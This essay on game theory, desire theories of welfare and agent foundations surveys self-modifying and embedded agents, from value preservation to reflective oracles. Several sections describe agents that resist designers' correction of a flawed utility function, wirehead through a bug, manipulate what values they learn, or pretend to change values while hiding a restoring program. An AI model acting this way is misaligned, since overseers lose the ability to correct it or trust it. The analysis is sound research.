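In an ordinary game with hidden information, a player may be unsure of another's tastes, but those tastes are settled before play begins. In a psychological game, utility depends on beliefs about what the players will do, and those beliefs must fit the behaviour they help to cause. Reasoning about what an action reveals can sometimes narrow the possibilities to one solution. Suppose Ann can end a game and get 1, or trust Bo, who then either shares, so that each gets 2, or grabs 4 and leaves her nothing. If he grabs, he loses 5β to guilt, where β is his estimate of the probability Ann gave to his sharing. If Ann is sensible, her trust shows that she gave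 sharing a probability of at least ½. Bo's β is therefore at least ½, which makes grabbing worth at most 1.5 to him, so he shares.

Other psychological games have no solution. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) show that the usual model of hidden information can represent a student who is more afraid of guessing wrongly when a classmate knows the answer, but not a player who wants to surprise his opponent. This is because the model's types contain beliefs about facts and other types but not about strategies. They therefore give each player an intended strategy, which others can have beliefs about, and an actual strategy, and require the two to match in equilibrium. If Bo has to settle on one action and wants to do whatever Ann doesn't expect, the two can't match, because Ann expects whatever he intends and he would then rather do something else.

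### Wanting to be badly off

Contrary Bo's circle can also arise with only one person. According to desire theories of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. Suppose Bo's only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has what he wants, so he is well off. If he isn't badly off, he lacks the only thing he wants, so he is badly off. The philosophers Chris Heathwood, Ben Bradley and Bradford Skow have written about this paradox, and Bradley argued in 2007 that no defence of desire theories fully escapes it.

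A person can want to be badly off without creating the paradox. Let Bo's other desires contribute r to his welfare, and count him as badly off if his total welfare is below zero. His desire to be badly off adds s if it comes true and subtracts s if it doesn't. With r = 5 and s = 2, his welfare is 3, so he is not badly off and the desire is frustrated. With r = −5 and the same s, his welfare is −3, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. The paradox arises only when r is at least −s and less than s, because the desire is then strong enough to change whether he is badly off.

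A desire to be *well* off causes the opposite problem: like the matching rule, it allows two solutions instead of none. With r = 1 and s = 2, Bo's welfare can be 3, if he is well off and so has what he wanted, or −1, if he isn't and doesn't. This desire is far more common than self-hatred. If Bo's welfare has a single level, something other than his desires has to determine it.

A defender of desire theories might say that nobody could want only to be badly off. Probably no actual person does, though people who feel they deserve punishment can come close. But a theory of welfare should not lead to a contradiction in a case that is merely strange. Others compare Bo to a man whose only belief is that he has no true beliefs. That man is just as puzzling, yet few philosophers conclude that the idea of truth is flawed. The comparison suggests that the problem isn't unique to desire theories, but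 it doesn't settle how well off Bo is. If Ann's utility includes his, hers is undefined too.

A more constructive reply lets welfare come in degrees. Let x be Bo's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 1 − x. Since he has no other desires, x = 1 − x, so his welfare is ½. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a consistent level of welfare for any desire about one's own welfare whose degree of satisfaction varies continuously with that welfare. But Bo might instead want his welfare to be below 0.6, with no credit for coming close. Then his welfare should be 1 if it is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so no level is consistent. To rule this out, the defender has to say that no desire is all-or-nothing, yet "below 0.6" seems a definite thing to want. Degrees also don't help with the desire to be well off. If that desire is satisfied to degree x, the equation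 is x = x, and every level of welfare is a solution.

Excluding people's desires about their own welfare from what counts towards it doesn't guarantee a consistent answer, because two people's desires can still form a circle. If Ann wants only that Bo be well off, and Bo wants only that Ann be badly off, neither has a desire about their own welfare, yet there is no consistent answer to whether each is well off. Excluding desires about anybody's welfare would remove the circle, but then a father would gain nothing when his wish for his daughter to flourish comes true.

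A less drastic limit sorts desires into levels, much as the rounds did for types. Welfare at level 0 counts only desires that aren't about welfare. Welfare at level 1 also counts desires about level-0 welfare, so the father's wish can count there. Every desire about welfare then has to specify a level, and no welfare level depends on itself. Suppose Bo's only desire is to be badly off at level 0. That desire doesn't count at level 0, so his welfare there is zero. Zero isn't bad, so his desire fails and his welfare at level 1 is −s, with no contradiction. But Bo can object that his actual desire was to be badly off, with no level mentioned, and that he is badly off at level 1.

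## Agents that evaluate and change their own values

Bo would be better off without his desire to be badly off, and perhaps he could get rid of it. An agent that can change its own values can treat its future self like another agent, except that it can decide what its future self will want.

### The case for keeping one's values

Suppose someone offers Ann a pill that would make her value flattery instead of truthfulness. She would be content after taking it, but she refuses because she decides by her current values, and a life of flattery does nothing for truthfulness. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced machines of any design will tend to preserve their utility functions unless somebody counteracts this tendency. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a machine that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to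 burn them. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even the small addition of a second aim, playing checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Hibbard turned the argument into a proof. In his model, a policy chooses both an action and the policy to follow next at each step, and the agent evaluates both by its present utility function. If switching to a new policy were strictly better than keeping the old one, the new policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation. That is impossible, because the old policy already chooses the best available action and next policy after every observation.

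The proof requires three conditions. The agent must discount the future at a constant rate, since otherwise it might disagree with its later self about how to weigh one week against the next. It must change its policy only for a strict improvement. And the environment must not be able to read or write the agent's program, so Bo can't read Ann's program to see what she values.

### Three ways to value the future

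Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that whether an agent keeps its values depends on how it calculates the value of changing them. In their model, each action a consists of an ordinary act and a choice of the agent's next utility function or policy. If h is the history before the action and h′ the history after the environment has responded, the three calculations are

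$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{next}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\big].$$

V is the value of continuing from h′, calculated the same way as the Q on its left. γ is the discount factor, π is the agent's current policy, and π_next is the policy it will have after the action. A hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The other two use their current utility function throughout, but only the realistic agent accounts for how changing itself will change its later actions.

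In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it gets 0.6 for each good move and 0 for each careless one, and each move counts half as much as the one before. It can play a good move now and either keep its utility function or use the bug. After using the bug, it would have no reason to play well.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of using the bug |
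|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.2 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it expects a utility of 1 at every step (discounted, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing well either way, so it is indifferent and might change itself by accident. A designer who thinks of the agent as separate from its environment is likely to build this kind of agent. The realistic agent sees that using the bug would get it 0.6 for the present move and nothing after that, so it doesn't use it.

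Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Unlike Hibbard's proof, theirs doesn't need the agent to break ties in favour of staying the same. It also allows harmless changes, such as faster code. (The agent can't choose among all possible policies, for the same reason that there is no set of all types, so Everitt and colleagues give names to some policies and let it choose among those.)

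A realistic agent is safe only if its initial utility function is right. If its designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant it to learn better values by changing its utility function, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

### When others respond to what an agent values

The theorem assumes that what the agent observes and how much utility it gets may depend on its ordinary actions, but not on which policy or utility function it has adopted. Everitt and colleagues describe this assumption as mainly technical.

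Suppose Ann has 10 units of effort for her aim, which is to promote truthfulness. Bo wants a park. He has b units that he will contribute only if Ann comes to care equally about both aims, and he can tell whether she does. If she changes, they will have 10 + b units between them and half will go to truthfulness. By her present values she should change if

$$\frac{10+b}{2}>10,$$

which means if b is more than 10. If b is 14, truthfulness gets 12 units instead of 10.

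Ann reaches this conclusion as a realistic agent, judging the future by her present utility function. She only has to predict correctly how Bo will respond. If she assumed that he would contribute the same amount whatever she valued, changing would always look like a mistake, because it would leave truthfulness with 5 units instead of 10 if he contributed nothing, and with 12 instead of 24 if he contributed 14.

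Bo has to gain as well, or he wouldn't make the offer. If he could spend his 14 units on the park by himself, he should refuse the deal, because it would leave the park with only 12. The deal would then only divide a fixed total, so one of them could gain only what the other lost. Both gain if Bo's units are useless without Ann, perhaps because his digger takes two people to operate, or if they would otherwise waste effort obstructing each other.

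Omohundro recognised exceptions of this kind from the start. He lists three, all arising because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. First, an agent may care directly about its own utility function. If it wants the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, its best option is to replace the function. Second, the function may take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is closest to Ann's case. An agent can give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let its enemies see this, which may deter them from attacking. Everitt and colleagues' assumption excludes the first exception, because utility can't depend on the agent's own modifications, and the third, because enemies can't respond to those modifications.

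*Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) collects many more examples. In one odd example, a machine that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

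Miller and colleagues argue that in these cases Ann does better by her present values if she changes them, because other people are responding to that change. This is their reply to the objection that she could behave differently and leave her values alone.

### Parfit's cases

Philosophers had discussed similar cases much earlier. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examined the self-interest theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. In one example, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, which he can pay only once they get there. The man can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so both know he won't pay, and he spends the night in the desert. He can't solve this by deciding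 to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. By his own aim, he would be better off as someone who kept promises even when doing so was worse for him.

In another case, which Parfit calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber can do little but flee.

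In Parfit's third case, a person's values affect her happiness through her own moods rather than through anyone else's response. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she works so hard that she sometimes collapses and becomes depressed. She believes that only happiness matters to how well her life goes. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall. So the assumption that values matter only through acts can fail even for someone who lives alone, because an embedded agent's own body is part of the world that responds to its values.

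David Gauthier thought that if the man in the desert makes himself trustworthy and gets his lift, it is rational for him to pay. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier held that the correct theory of rational conduct tells people to keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and to maximise their own utility otherwise, because people who accept this theory often do better. Parfit (2001) replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. The robbery supports Parfit, since it was sensible to take the drug but not to beg the robber to shoot.

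This dispute matters less for Ann because her utility function changes, not just her disposition. When she gives 12 units to the park, she is doing what she wants under her new values, although judged by her old values the gift is a loss she had to accept to get Bo's help.

### Pretending to change

Ann would do even better if Bo wrongly believed she had changed. She could then take his 14 units and spend all 24 on truthfulness. Parfit points out that appearing trustworthy can be better than being trustworthy, so he assumes that people can't deceive one another.

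Whether Ann should pretend depends on how likely she is to succeed and what happens if she fails. Let p be the probability that Bo believes her pretence, and assume that he always recognises a real change. If she loses only his help when she fails, pretending gives truthfulness 10 + 14p units on average, which is more than 12 if p is above 1/7. If he would also destroy everything she has, pretending gives 24p, which is more than 12 if p is above ½. A real change is therefore her best option only if Bo is good at detecting pretence or punishes it harshly enough.

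Bo has the same problem as a responder in Levine's model, except that the other player's type can change. Miller and colleagues expect agents in his position to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also describe a subtler fraud, in which an agent really changes its values but hides a program that will later restore the old ones. The changed agent would have a reason to find and remove the program, since the reversal would be a disaster by its new values.

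Even a sincere change of values can turn out badly by Ann's original values. Suppose she accepts Bo's offer, and Cy later offers the two of them 30 more units if they abandon truthfulness altogether. By her new values, the present arrangement is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, and Cy's offer is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 54 = 27. She accepts, which leaves nothing for her original aim. In Miller and colleagues' version, a paperclip maximiser that has allied itself with a thumbtack maximiser later agrees to hate paperclips. They suggest that an agent could, before its first change, make itself averse to any later change that would be a loss by its original values. But each provision Ann adds to protect her old aim may make Bo less confident that she has adopted his.

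### Influencing the values one will learn

Ann knew what she would value if she accepted Bo's offer. An agent that is still learning its values doesn't know, but it can often influence the answer, for instance by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before choosing it can ask which is right. Armstrong proposes that it evaluate each action a by

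$$\sum_w P(w\mid e,a)\sum_u u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w),$$

where e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The agent therefore evaluates each world by the values it would have there. The table compares this method with using its present values, an even mix of the two.

| Method | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 1 | 1.5 |
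| Values it would have in each world | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, when it is sure the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5 under the even mix. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. These results are worth 0.5 and 1.5 under the even mix, for an average of 1, so an agent that uses its present values refuses to ask, showing the same resistance to learning as a realistic agent. Under the values it would have after asking, the two results are worth 1 and 3, for an average of 2, so an agent that uses Armstrong's formula asks.

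But the formula isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. If it is sure to be told "cake", asking leads to one cake worth 1, and it prefers to stay ignorant and cause three deaths. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u)).$$

The agent can expect to learn by asking, but its actions must not change, on average, how likely it thinks each utility function is to be correct. If it is sure the answer would be "cake", it must already value cake.

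This condition also has a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but will only find out later which is which. If it doesn't ask about its values, it will make three of the easy thing, which is worth 1.5. If it asks, it will be told that it should value the hard one, and it will make one of those, which is worth 1. On average neither utility function becomes more likely, so the condition holds, but the agent still doesn't want to ask. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are hard to make. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

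His other approach is to compensate the agent for the change. Suppose it has utility function u, and an approved signal will switch it to v. When the switch happens, its utility becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u),$$

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The first expectation is the amount of v that it expects if the switch occurs. The second is the amount of u it would have expected if the signal had failed, and the designers include a tiny chance of failure so that this is defined. If the agent expects 10 from keeping u and 30 from v, its utility after the switch is v − 30 + 10, which it expects to be 10. If it could rig the process so that v promised 50, the formula would subtract 50, and it would still expect 10. So it has no reason to seek the switch, prevent it or influence what v will be. With this compensation, Ann would be indifferent even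 to Bo's offer, because the formula would cancel the gain.

The drawback is that the agent acts as though its present values will last. Suppose Ann can get 5 units for truthfulness today or 6 next week, and her values will change tomorrow. She waits for the 6, but by next week she no longer wants them, so she gets neither. She would also destroy anything her later self would treasure if doing so brought her even the slightest gain today. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup, though he accepts that it may be undesirable. The agent also has no particular reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it could build helpers that lack such a mechanism.

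### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as an addict's desire for a drug, from second-order desires, such as the addict's wish not to act on that desire. He thought that caring which desires one acts on was essential to being a person. Richard Jeffrey took up preferences among preferences in 1974, and his decision theory handles them easily because "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition that can have a desirability. Suppose Ann smokes and her desirabilities are as follows.

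| | Ann smokes | Ann abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers to smoke | 4 | 2 |
| She prefers to abstain | 0 | 10 |

As long as Ann prefers to smoke, smoking is better for her than abstaining. But it would be better still if she preferred to abstain and did so. A single utility function represents both her craving and her wish to be rid of it, so she doesn't need a separate one for each level of preference.

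She can still ask whether she endorses these numbers, and then whether she endorses the standard she used to judge them. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority merely by being about another desire. A teenager who wants to crave cigarettes to fit in has a second-order desire that is worse than the first-order indifference it opposes. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, and that it is then pointless to ask about higher levels. People may well stop asking in this way, but that doesn't show that they are right to stop where they do.

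The regress is less of a threat when Ann has a finite list of utility functions to choose from. For each one, she can work out which function on the list she would choose if she had it. Following these choices must eventually lead either to a function she would keep or to a cycle. A cycle could arise if a spontaneous Ann would rather be disciplined and a disciplined Ann would rather be spontaneous. A function she would keep is a fixed point, where she can stably stop. But under Everitt and colleagues' assumption, she would keep any utility function she had, including the one that assigns value to flattery, so stability can't be what makes values worth having.

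Whether Ann gains by taking the job that would bring her values round to Bo's can also depend on what "my values" means. Suppose the job would set back her present aim by 3 units, Bo's payoff will be 8 either way, and she gives him a regard weight of 0.5 if he shares "my values" and 0 otherwise. If "my values" means the values she has now, he doesn't share them in either case, and taking the job is worth −3 to her. If it means whatever values she has at the time, he will share them once she takes the job, which is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1.

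Judging by Ann's present utility function doesn't settle the matter, because she could have either preference at present. The second preference makes her utility depend on her own modifications, so the theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover her. It also gives her a reason to adopt the values of whoever is happiest, regardless of what those values are, which is hard to accept in someone who is supposed to care about people because of their values. The first preference avoids this problem, but if Ann later came to see that some of her values were mistaken, her present utility function would assign no value to her then caring about people who had been right all along.

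### Trusting a successor

Even if Ann's successor is certain to share her values, it might reason badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in work on tiling agents, which are agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves. Suppose Ann acts only when she can prove that an act is safe. She wants to hand over to a successor that has the same aim, follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. She can't foresee everything it will do, so she must prove that any act it proves safe is in fact safe. Since it uses her proof system, she must prove that her own proofs can be trusted.

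Löb's theorem rules this out in any useful form. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Suppose Ann's system can prove "if this system can prove that the plan is safe, the plan is safe". Logicians can construct a sentence, S, that amounts to "if this system can prove S, the plan is safe". The argument then goes as follows.

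1. If the system could prove S, it could also prove that it had proved S. Combining the two, it could prove that the plan is safe.
2. By its trust in itself, the plan would then be safe.
3. So the system has shown that if it can prove S, the plan is safe. But that is what S says, so it has proved S.
4. It can therefore prove that it has proved S, and it follows that the plan is safe.

Nothing in this argument depends on what the plan is. A system that trusted itself about every plan could prove every plan safe, including one to burn down the house. (The same theorem has a more welcome use when programs that can read one another's code decide whether to cooperate.)

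Ann can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system. If her system consists of some basic axioms plus the assumption that those axioms are sound, she can approve a successor that uses only the basic axioms. But each successor has to be weaker than the one before. If she starts with ten such assumptions, each stating that the axioms and assumptions before it are sound, the tenth successor has none left and can't approve another. An agent meant to improve itself indefinitely would therefore lose some reasoning ability with each improvement.

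*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its code the machine can rewrite. The first agent then faces only an easier problem of trust, for which the paper offers a solution. The problem is much harder if the successor can act.

Ann might also stop demanding proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers systems that estimate quantities from heuristic arguments and revise the estimates when better arguments appear. If such a system trusts itself and learns that an argument for a high estimate exists, it should raise its estimate even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, because the system can later revise its estimate, whereas a proof is final. But the paper claims only that this kind of self-trust is plausible.

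The obstacle also affects agents that don't choose by searching for proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when combined with sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper presents two replacements that avoid the obstacle and are meant to describe human-like knowledge and belief. A consistent logic is a first step, but Ann also needs reason to think her successor will reason correctly.

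The problem still looked unsolved in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 work on embedded versions of AIXI mentioned at the start is about how an agent can include itself among its hypotheses. If Ann could do this, she might predict her successor well, but she would still be relying on her own reasoning.

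## Agents that predict one another inside the same world

Unlike a successor, Bo exists at the same time as Ann, and each is trying to predict the other. Researchers have built several theories of embedded agents to handle this. Ideally, such a theory would let Ann and Bo predict each other without contradiction, and would let the value Ann gives an outcome depend on what Bo values. Researchers have made real progress on the first goal, but their theories mostly treat utility much as AIXI does.

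### The agent as a piece of the world

In AIXI, the agent and the environment are separate machines. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation in two steps. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then rewrite or erase them, although a separate device still ran the code. Then they removed the device, so that the environment computes the agent. The agent is now part of the environment's state, such as the contents of one tape of a Turing machine or a patch of cells in a cellular automaton.

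Let $\pi_t$ be the state of that piece at step t. The value of its history so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns this history into each possible next state. Each next state contributes the utility u of the history up to that point, multiplied by a discount γ, plus the value of whatever may follow. The best agent is the highest-value initial state that fits within a fixed number of bits. The formula has no separate actions or observations, because everything the agent does or sees is part of how its state changes.

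In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a square of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other moving patterns can drift in and destroy the heart. If successive steps count for ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, a design whose heart has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step is worth about 0.82, and one with an 80 percent chance is worth about 0.67. The first is the better agent even if nothing in it represents the aim of protecting a heart. Whoever chooses the initial state applies u from outside. Orseau and Ring point out that u is part of the definition of V and need not appear anywhere in the agent.

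This gives Ann part of what she wants. After the first step, the piece of the world that u evaluates can grow to include the whole environment, so u could be written to be high only when Bo does well and shares her values. But the person who writes u would need a rule, such as Oesterheld's, for inferring Bo's values from his cells. And if Bo is an agent of the same kind, his utility function isn't in the world either. Suppose a lamp stays lit exactly as long as Bo's heart survives. A designer who wanted the heart to survive and one who wanted the lamp lit would choose the same Bo. Ann's utility depends only on the state of the world, so it can't depend on which designer he had.

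The framework also doesn't show Ann how to predict Bo. Even working out the consequences of her own acts changes the world she is reasoning about. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring every possible agent and picking the best. That agent may or may not be good at reasoning about itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied agents that are part of their world and treat their own future versions as an ordinary part of it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), some naive ways of reasoning allow these agents to put off an important task forever, like the agent with the button.

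*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* grants that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), called the framework elegant but concluded that it is not the basis of a solution.

### A grain of truth

Ann can learn to predict Bo only if one of her hypotheses fits him. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and always choose the best reply to their beliefs. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes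 the best replies to beliefs about that same set.

It is easy to find a small set of strategies that also contains the best replies to them. Suppose Ann and Bo play the prisoner's dilemma every day, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until day n or until the other defects, then defect forever". If Ann is sure that Bo will start defecting on day 10, and she cares enough about the future, her best reply is to start on day 9, which is also in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set no longer contains every best reply once it includes strategies like tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

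Adding the missing reply to Bo's list doesn't solve the problem. Bo now has one more strategy to account for, so his best reply may change to one that isn't on Ann's list. If she adds that, her best reply may change again.

This is why neither of two AIXIs has a hypothesis that fits the other. Giving both agents more computing power recreates the problem at a higher level. If Ann had a device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts, she could predict ordinary programs, but she couldn't predict Bo if he had the same device.

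### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way around this. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. Theirs answers questions about programs that use the oracle itself. A question consists of a machine M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that always halt with a 0 or a 1, the oracle O is reflective if

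$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds.

This freedom prevents the liar paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes or always answered no. But if it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle may randomize its answer.

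Ann and the contrary Bo can use the same device. Suppose each has a program that outputs 1 for caring about the other and 0 for not caring. Ann's program checks whether Bo is more likely than not to care about her, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Bo's program runs the same check on Ann and outputs the opposite. Let a and b be Ann's and Bo's probabilities of caring.

- If a is above ½, Bo's program gets the answer yes, so b is 0. Ann's program then gets the answer no, so a is 0, which is a contradiction.
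- If a is below ½, then b is 1, which makes a equal to 1, another contradiction.
- So a is exactly ½. If b were above or below ½, a would be 1 or 0, so b is ½ as well.

With definite answers, Ann's threshold rule had no solution because her response jumps from 0 to 1. The oracle's freedom at the threshold fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line, which gives the rule a solution. Fallenstein and colleagues' proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem that covers rules of this kind.

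But the solution doesn't make Ann care exactly when Bo does, as she wanted, and her original rule still has no solution. The oracle's answers are independent of one another, so on any given day there is a ¼ chance that both care and a ¼ chance that neither does. Ann therefore matches Bo only half the time, even though her estimate of his probability is perfect.

If Bo follows the same rule as Ann, there are three solutions, with both probabilities equal to 0, ½ or 1, and each has its own reflective oracle. This is an instance of a theorem by Fallenstein and colleagues. Agents of their kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when their oracle is reflective on the relevant questions, and every Nash equilibrium has such an oracle. The oracle therefore determines one solution for everybody, but the theory gives Ann no reason to prefer that solution to another. It also matters that she and Bo share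 an oracle. If hers came from the solution in which both care and his from the one in which neither does, she would care about him without his caring about her.

Caring was a program's output in this example. Fallenstein and colleagues' own agents have ordinary utility functions, each a table that gives every outcome a fixed number between 0 and 1. To choose between two actions, an agent sets up a machine that outputs 1 with probability

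$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2},$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions' results, and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. If action 1 is worth 0.6 and action 0 is worth 0.8, the probability is 0.4, so the agent takes action 0. Ann's table could include a number for "Bo prospers and shares my values", but someone has to fill in every number before she consults the oracle.

A theorist could go further and let the probability of outputting 1 represent a degree of regard. With enough questions, Ann's program can estimate Bo's probability to any precision and then adopt it, while his adopts 1 minus hers. Each then has half of full regard for the other, as in the earlier solution with unrestricted weights. The oracle would be finding consistent weights instead of consistent predictions. This would bring regard into the theory, but the weights would still have to enter a utility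 function, and the fixed table has no place for them.

### Learning to predict one's equals

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct the large set of strategies that the grain-of-truth problem requires. The set contains every policy that a machine can compute with random bits and a reflective oracle. This includes all computable policies and, for a wide range of prior beliefs over the set, the best replies to those beliefs. Ann and Bo can therefore both be Bayesians who hold such beliefs and play best replies, and each will still be among the possibilities the other considers.

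They also showed that an ordinary program can approximate one of these oracles. At stage k, the program has rough answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the machines concerned for k steps. It then looks for more precise answers that also cover the next question, and backtracks if it finds none. Every answer eventually settles, but no one can be sure when it has. Mathematicians call an oracle that can be approximated this way limit computable.

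A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues use the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Each could do better by changing its routine, but suppose each starts with a strong belief that any departure from it will bring zero reward forever. Neither tries anything else, so neither discovers that this belief is wrong.

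The remedy is to explore, as in Thompson sampling, where an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that some limit-computable strategies of this type work in any computable game with any number of players. As time passes, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1. The team, which includes Leike and Taylor, says that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem for known games, and that the new paper does.

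These agents may never learn what the others would do in situations that don't arise. This is a serious gap for Ann, because until Bo's values conflict with his interests, she can't tell from his behaviour whether he would drop them as soon as they did. Like the original AIXI, each agent also maximises only the discounted rewards in its own percepts. Bo's values therefore affect what Ann should expect from him, but not how much she values his welfare.

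### Universal agents that model themselves

Reflective oracles are complicated, so a simpler repair would be welcome. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* tests the direct repair mentioned at the start, in which AIXI predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and calls the result joint AIXI. The test environment simply returns each bit the agent outputs.

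Joint AIXI's predictor can fail even when the environment only echoes the agent's actions. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of echoes falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem in the same environment. If Ann used joint AIXI and Bo only repeated her words, she might never become reliably sure that he would do it again.

Joint AIXI may still work, because an adversary chose the troublesome actions, no program can compute them, and the agent's own policy may never produce them. The predictor's probabilities also add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment that never stops, even with adversarial actions. It is not known whether this also works for environments with randomness. The paper favours a version of AIXI with a reflective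 oracle, but notes that such an agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed a fuller theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. Ann's action is therefore evidence about which universe she is in, and so about Bo. As in Jeffrey's theory, she calculates the expected utility of each action conditional on taking it, and chooses the action with the highest.

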